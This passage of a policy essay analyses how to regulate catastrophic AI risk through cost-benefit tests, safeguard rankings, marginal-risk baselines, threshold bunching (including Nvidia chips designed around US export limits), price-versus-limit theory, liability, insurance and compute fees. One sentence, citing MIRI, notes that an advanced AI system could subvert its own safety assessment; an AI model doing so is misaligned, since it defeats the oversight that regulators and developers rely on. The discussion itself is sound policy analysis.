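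Putting a finite value on extinction helps only a little. At $10 million a life, 8 billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth $80 million, even without counting future generations. The value of a statistical life was never meant to price the loss of everyone. A regulator would probably have to choose a maximum severity for the calculation and handle anything worse with a limit, which is an ethical choice that can't be settled by safety engineering.

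### A safeguard worth $5 billion or $5 million

Even when the severity of an event is fixed, the duty can depend almost entirely on its probability. Suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly chance of an event that would kill 10 million people. If that chance is one in 10,000, the safeguard lowers it by one in 20,000 and saves an expected 500 lives a year, worth $5 billion at $10 million per life. If the chance is one in 10 million, the same safeguard saves an expected half a life a year, worth $5 million.

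The table shows whether a developer would have to adopt the safeguard if it cost $200 million a year.

| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Expected lives saved a year | Value | Required by an ordinary cost-benefit test? | Required if firms must spend up to ten times the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
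| 1 in a million | 5 | $50 million | No | Yes |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | $5 million | No | No |

Nobody can measure which row is correct. If the chance were one in 10,000 a year, there would be a 99.9% chance of getting through ten years without the event, so a safe decade would give a regulator almost no evidence of the actual risk. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident from known failure rates, which AI lacks. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give a very broad range rather than a clear line.

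Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about different steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the combined estimate towards a convenient answer. This would reduce bias, but the experts' errors could still multiply. If an attack has five steps and each expert's estimate is three times too low, the combined estimate is 243 times too low.

A regulator can still act without knowing the probability. Suppose it thinks there is a 4% chance that the top row is right and a 96% chance that the bottom row is. The expected value of the safeguard is then about $205 million a year, just enough to justify the cost. The high estimate contributes almost all of this value. The dispute would therefore shift to whether that estimate has a 4% or a 0.4% chance of being right, which experts might find almost as hard to settle as the probability itself.

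A developer would have to adopt any safeguard that cost less than $5 million a year, whichever estimate was right, because it would pass in every row.

Whether a developer must adopt an expensive safeguard depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. A British employer must show that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable, and an AI developer under the same rule would struggle to show this without a credible estimate of the probability of harm. Under the Benzene decision, an American regulator must first show that the risk is significant, which would be hard for the same reason. The lack of evidence would therefore lead to more safeguards under the British rule than under the American one.

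### Ranking safeguards without the probability

A developer can also compare safeguards with each other. In this invented example, all three safeguards reduce the same risk, but nobody knows how large that risk is.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Share of the risk it removes | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of suspicious accounts | $5 million | 20% | $250,000 |
| Better filters on dangerous requests | $20 million | 50% | $400,000 |
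| Tighter security against insiders | $50 million | 10% | $5 million |

The order is the same whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. A developer that paid for insider security but refused the filters would get less safety for more money either way, so an inspector could object without estimating the risk.

The ranking doesn't show when a developer can stop adding safeguards, but a regulator could compare developers. If most of them pay for safeguards that cost $400,000 per percentage point, one that refuses to pay $250,000 per point should have to explain why. The regulator could also require developers to spend a set share of their research budget on safeguards, starting with the best value.

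Someone still has to estimate what share of the risk each safeguard removes. Testers can measure how many attempted attacks a filter blocks, but the attackers who get past it may be the most capable ones, so blocking half the attempts might remove much less than half the risk. Comparing safeguards against different dangers is even harder, because a developer choosing between protections against biological misuse and hacking has to know at least which risk is larger, and by roughly how much.

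### Little agreed practice to copy

Most British employers never have to do these calculations, because they can follow good practice. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also finds no stable scientific consensus, and says that emerging practices often don't fit established risk management. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by MIRI, a research institute that is very pessimistic about advanced AI, adds that in mature fields the system under assessment can't subvert the assessment.

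Some good practice does exist, though. Several companies filter requests about biological weapons, for example, so a regulator could reasonably ask a developer with a similar model why it doesn't. The Code of Practice often expects signatories to go further and match the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. Raman and colleagues argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", with a margin for error, and the same approach would suit an early list of good practice. Inspectors could enforce a short list of proven safeguards while researchers worked on the rest.

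Industry practice can also get worse. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that Google announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to compete with OpenAI. If every large company did the same, a duty to follow industry practice would weaken without any change in the law.

### Competition and drifting baselines

Competition affects the ALARP calculation, which includes time as well as money, so a developer could argue that three months of extra testing would cost it $1 billion in lost sales. A law that applied the same duty to every rival in a market would reduce this loss, because their products would be delayed too, but it wouldn't help against rivals outside the law's reach.

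A developer can also argue that its model adds little risk because other models offer the same help. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* says it is generally sensible to focus on this added, or marginal, risk, but notes that some companies' frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

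The result depends on the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a choice between a fixed historical standard and a marginal one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly distinguishes a world without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that companies' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

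If a rule let each new model raise the risk of an attack by up to 5% over the level at the time, twenty models could each pass and together multiply the risk by about 2.7. If the rule instead capped the total increase at 20% above the level before modern AI, the fourth model would fail, but its developer could fairly complain that the first three had used up most of the allowance.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the concept of marginal risk justifies unacceptable risks. One claim in the discussion is that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from each should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. That is roughly true when the risks are small, but a reply disputes it with the example of three developers that each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is then 99.2%, and it would still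 be 96% if one developer stopped. Each developer could therefore say that it added only about three percentage points.

European rules already use a marginal test in one place. The Code of Practice exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. But it also lets one developer lower the required security for many others by releasing a powerful model for download.

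ALARP has the same weakness if a regulator judges each developer separately. Suppose ten developers offer equally dangerous models, and a filter costing each of them $20 million a year would halve the danger only if all ten installed it. Each developer could refuse on the grounds that its own filter would save nobody, because attackers would switch to another model. Yet all ten filters would cost $200 million a year in total, and they would be worth $500 million if they halved a one-in-100,000 chance of 10 million deaths. A regulator could therefore value each safeguard as if every developer with a similar model had adopted it, at least for developers under its jurisdiction.

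## How firms respond to thresholds, and when a price works better

When crossing a threshold in size or power would bring expensive new duties, some firms stop just short of it. Economists call this bunching, because firms or products cluster just below the threshold. The clearest case in AI is Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips since 2022, and Nvidia has repeatedly built new chips to fit under the limits.

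### Two tests, and chips that failed only one

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls American exports, began to require a licence to send certain chips to China. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two tests. One was a performance score, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, which was the limit. The other was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes a second. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

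A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds. The rule was formally a trigger, but the agency presumed it would refuse most applications, so in practice the rule worked as a limit.

Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached the limits on both performance and connection speed. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* describes how the company then built the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These chips exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second, but their processors were as fast as before. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the performance limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, says in its technical report that it trained V3, one of the best open models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

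### The density test and the chips that followed

In October 2023 the agency dropped the connection test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the agency believed that the chips Nvidia had designed around the test could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its connections.

The agency also wanted to stop Chinese companies from using larger numbers of weaker chips. Lowering the performance limit to 1,600 would have done this, but would also have covered gaming and obsolete chips. So the agency added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. New chips do more computing per square millimetre than old ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors,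 Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) calls the new test "designed to preempt future workarounds".

The table shows the 2023 rules for sending data-centre chips to China.

| Performance score | Density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, usually refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, usually refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | To notify the agency, which had 25 days to decide |
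| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | To notify the agency, which had 25 days to decide |
| Anything lower | Anything lower | Nothing under this rule |

The notification tier made the rule graded, but Nvidia could design chips to fall below the lower threshold too. Within weeks, the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis published the specifications of three new chips for China.

| Chip | Performance score | Density | Line it just avoided |
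|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Score of 1,600 |

The second rule still had some effect, because the H20 scored only 15% as much as the H100 and so was far worse for training. But neither test measured memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 had. Memory speed matters most when a finished model is answering questions, and the H20 was good at that.

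In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well. That August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

Buyers can also respond to a threshold's starting date. When companies asked for more time to prepare, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay to the first rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

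### The chip rules at the end of 2026

Since January 2026 the agency has considered some licences for China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. It names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so this time the agency seems to have set the limit to fit an existing chip.

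The rule makes bunching harder because only chips already on sale in the United States qualify, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to score 20,999 and export it on these terms. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment. Sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its American sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports a 25% tariff on eligible chips that pass through the United States on the way. The policy therefore combines a performance limit, a cap on volume and a price.

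So far, the price has not determined how many chips China gets. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter. It has since stopped shipping them, without saying why or for how long.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send chips to a data centre if they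 know it will rent more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The limit is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Running at half speed, that many chips would need about ten months to reach the European Union's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

An obvious way to stay under a threshold is to divide the computing among several data centres, so the rule adds together the capacity of centres that share work over a network. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest. The agency also added licence requirements for five countries where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

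In four years the agency has dropped one measure, added two and extended the rules from shipments to rentals. It made each change at least partly because of how firms had responded to the previous rules.

### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law is a better case for measuring what bunching costs an economy than the chip case, which involves too few products to show it. A firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow a special procedure for mass redundancies, among other duties.

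In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. Normally the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but in France more than twice as many firms had 49 employees as had 50. Using a model in which more capable managers run larger firms, the economists estimated how expensive the rules that start at 50 employees must be to explain the bulge below 50, the gap just above it and the shortage of larger firms.

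They estimated that the rules cost firms above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated loss to the whole economy was 3.4% of GDP if wages could fall only partly in response, and 1.3% if they could adjust fully. These figures don't include the value of what workers gain from the rules.

Later research by Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu suggests that some firms were under-reporting their staff rather than holding back from hiring. If so, the true economic cost is lower, but the threshold still changed what firms told the government. Under a 2019 law, many duties now apply only after a firm has been over the threshold for five years in a row.

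### Why a gradual rise causes less bunching

Suppose a firm loses €1,000 a year if it is one worker short of its best size, €4,000 if it is two short, €9,000 if it is three short, and so on, with the loss rising with the square of the gap. Reaching 50 workers brings duties that cost €25,000 a year. A firm whose best size is 52 will stop at 49, because being three workers short costs it only €9,000. Firms whose best size is 50, 51 or 53 will stop at 49 too.

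The government could replace the €25,000 jump with a charge of €1,000 for each worker above 49. The firm best suited to 52 workers would then gain nothing by shrinking, because employing one fewer would save it €1,000 in charges but lose it €1,000 by leaving it one worker short of its best size. A firm with 74 workers would pay €25,000, the same as under the old rule. The government can therefore place the same burden on larger firms and remove nearly all the bunching.

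A large jump also gives firms more reason to game the measurement. With the jump, a firm with 50 workers saves €25,000 by hiding one of them, compared with €1,000 under the gradual charge.

### Do AI models bunch below compute thresholds?

Nobody appears to have found a cluster of AI models just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, but one would be hard to detect. The French researchers could count firms across a whole economy, but only a few dozen AI models are anywhere near these thresholds. An outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two also can't distinguish 9 × 10²⁴ operations from 1.1 × 10²⁵.

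A model can also fall below a threshold without its developer trying to avoid regulation. By the standard formula, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Its developer was short of chips and used them efficiently, which is enough to explain the low figure.

Bunching should also be weaker for AI models than for chips. A chip above the export limit lost nearly the whole Chinese market, while a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations mainly brings its developer more testing and paperwork. For a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, that is a small burden compared with the benefit of a better model. If lawmakers attached heavier duties to the same thresholds, such as a long wait before release, developers would have more reason to stay below them or to rely on distillation and inference, which mostly don't count toward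 the thresholds. A company that judges its own models may similarly prefer not to declare that one has crossed a capability threshold.

### Weitzman's rule for choosing between a price and a limit

Prices avoid the jump at a threshold, but a regulator that doesn't know how much it will cost firms to comply can't predict how much a given price will reduce risk. The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares prices with quantity limits under this uncertainty.

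If the regulator knew what it costs firms to cut pollution, it could get the same result with a limit or a price. If it misjudges that cost, a limit still fixes the amount of pollution, but firms may have to pay far more or less than expected to meet it. With a price, firms cut pollution until avoiding another unit would cost more than the price, so they may pollute more or less than expected. That matters little if an extra unit does about the same harm however much pollution there already is, and a price is then better. But if each extra unit does much more harm than the last, polluting more than expected could be disastrous, so a limit is better.

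For cutting pollution, the formula is:

advantage of a price = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here *c* is how quickly the cost of cutting another unit rises as firms cut more, *b* is how quickly the harm from another unit rises as pollution increases, and σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of cost. A price works better than a limit if *c* is larger than *b*, and worse if it is smaller. The formula assumes that the cost of cutting another unit and the harm from another unit both rise in straight lines.

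Suppose a regulator expects that the best policy is to cut pollution by 50 tonnes, the point at which removing the last tonne costs $100 and prevents $100 of harm. It can either require a 50-tonne cut or charge firms $100 for each tonne they still emit. Then every tonne turns out to cost $12 more to remove than the regulator expected.

| | Harm rises gently (*b* = 1, *c* = 3) | Harm steepens sharply (*b* = 3, *c* = 1) |
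|---|---|---|
| Best cut at the true cost | 47 tonnes | 47 tonnes |
| Cut under the limit | 50 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Cut under the price | 46 tonnes | 38 tonnes |
| Loss from using the limit | $18 | $18 |
| Loss from using the price | $2 | $162 |

In the first case, firms facing the price cut one tonne too few, which hardly matters. In the second, removing a tonne costs about the same however many firms have already removed, so when the cost is slightly higher than expected, they cut nine tonnes too few, where harm is climbing fastest. The losses would be the same if the cost were $12 lower than expected. With σ² = 144 in the formula, the price has an advantage of $16 in the first case and a disadvantage of $144 in the second, which matches the table.

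Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that a regulator can do better than either a fixed price or a fixed limit by setting a price that rises with the harm. In both examples, firms would then cut exactly 47 tonnes. But to set such a price, the regulator has to know the shape of the harm curve, which nobody knows for AI.

### Which AI dangers suit a price

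A price suits AI harms that add up case by case, such as fraud or faulty advice. The thousandth fraud does about as much damage as the first, so *b* is close to zero.

A limit suits dangers where a little more capability or access could make a catastrophe much more likely. Whether AI has many such dangers is disputed, but long attacks and AI that improves AI are plausible examples. The harm a model could do and the cost of controlling it are both uncertain, and they may rise together, because a sudden advance could make the model both more dangerous and harder to control. Stavins (1996) showed in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* that this kind of correlation strengthens the case for a limit. Under a price, firms would respond to the higher cost by doing less about safety when it had become more important.

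However, Weitzman's result doesn't support compute thresholds. It concerns a cap on the harmful thing itself, whereas a compute threshold triggers duties for individual models without capping the total danger.

### Strict liability and the harm nobody can pay for

One way to put a price on AI risk is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which is a bumpy rule in Kolber's sense. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that following common practice doesn't always count as reasonable care. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat's owners liable for lacking a working radio, although few tugs carried one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost.

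Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. It therefore has a reason to keep reducing risk as long as doing so costs less than the damages it expects to avoid, and no official has to decide how much care was reasonable.

The main objection to liability is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe. If a company is worth $50 billion, a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm costs it no more than one that does $50 billion, so its owners have too little reason to prevent the larger one. And if the disaster killed most people, no court would be left to award damages.

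In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for. The court would add these damages for the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct had risked.

Suppose a flaw in a company's system has a one-in-100 chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 million of harm, and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster.

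| Yearly risk | Expected harm | Expected payment without punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller accident | $1 million | $1 million |
| Disaster | $10 million | $0.5 million |

The company avoids paying for $9.5 million a year of expected harm. The smaller accident happens once a century on average, so a court could recover this amount by adding $950 million in punitive damages each time. The company could afford the total of about $1.05 billion, and its expected payments would then equal the full expected harm.

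The calculation depends on the probability of the disaster, which nobody knows. If the chance were one in 10,000, the punitive damages would have to be $9.5 billion, or 95 times the compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. American courts also usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's proposal would require a change in the law.

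Liability also works only if smaller accidents of the same kind come before the catastrophe. An agent that might one day do enormous damage will probably cause some lesser accidents first, but a model that helps someone build a biological weapon may cause no harm at all until the weapon works. In that case, liability would provide little warning and little money, and a limit or a required safeguard would be more useful.

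### Compulsory insurance

Weil also proposes that developers carry insurance, which would let victims recover more than a company's own assets. If insurers charged less for safer models, developers would pay for a remote risk every year through their premiums, and could pay less by reducing it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, makes a similar proposal modeled on nuclear power, with strict but limited liability for developers.

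Insurers have few AI accidents to base a premium on. Trout replies that nuclear insurers had the same problem and responded by studying how an accident might happen, inspecting plants and pressing for better safety. An insurer with its own money at stake also has more reason than a developer to look for signs that a system is unsafe.

The nuclear example supports the critics too. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers offered only $60 million of cover per reactor, and the government promised another $500 million. Now, if one plant has a serious accident, the owners of all the others must contribute, which brings the total cover to roughly $16 billion and gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. AI developers could form a similar pool.

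But the Act also caps the industry's liability at that total. As Kierans and colleagues note, the cap doesn't limit the harm an accident could do. Operators pay nothing for damage above the cap, so the price gives them no incentive to prevent it. Kierans and colleagues still suggest that a cap could persuade AI developers to adopt strict, certified safety practices. That could be a reasonable trade, but the certified practices would then have to control the largest risks on their own.

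Developers might also argue that they shouldn't pay for what criminals do with their models. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to have a similar responsibility. That responsibility would be easier to apply to a company that runs its own model than to one that released a model for download years earlier.

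### Fees on compute

A government can charge a fee on compute without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit, and without estimating the probability of harm. Suppose the rate were $1 million per 10²⁵ operations. A developer using 9 × 10²⁴ would pay $900,000, and one using 1.1 × 10²⁵ would pay $1.1 million, so neither would have much reason to stop below 10²⁵. The government could charge for inference as well as training, and splitting a model into smaller ones wouldn't reduce the fee.

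However, the fee would depend on how much computing a developer used, not on how dangerous its model was. A developer that added excellent safeguards would pay as much as one that added none, and the developer of a small model built for hacking would pay almost nothing. Safety tests use computing too, so a fee that included them would make testing more expensive.

A higher price for computing could reduce safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modelled competing developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. When the developers were alike, a higher price led to more safety only if extra spending improved performance faster than it improved safety. If it improved safety faster, the higher price made a disaster more likely.

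A government could instead refund part of the fee to developers whose safeguards do well in an independent test. That would reward safety as well as smaller training runs, but someone would have to decide how much each safeguard was worth. The refund would need to rise gradually with the test score, because a single passing score would give developers a new threshold to aim for.
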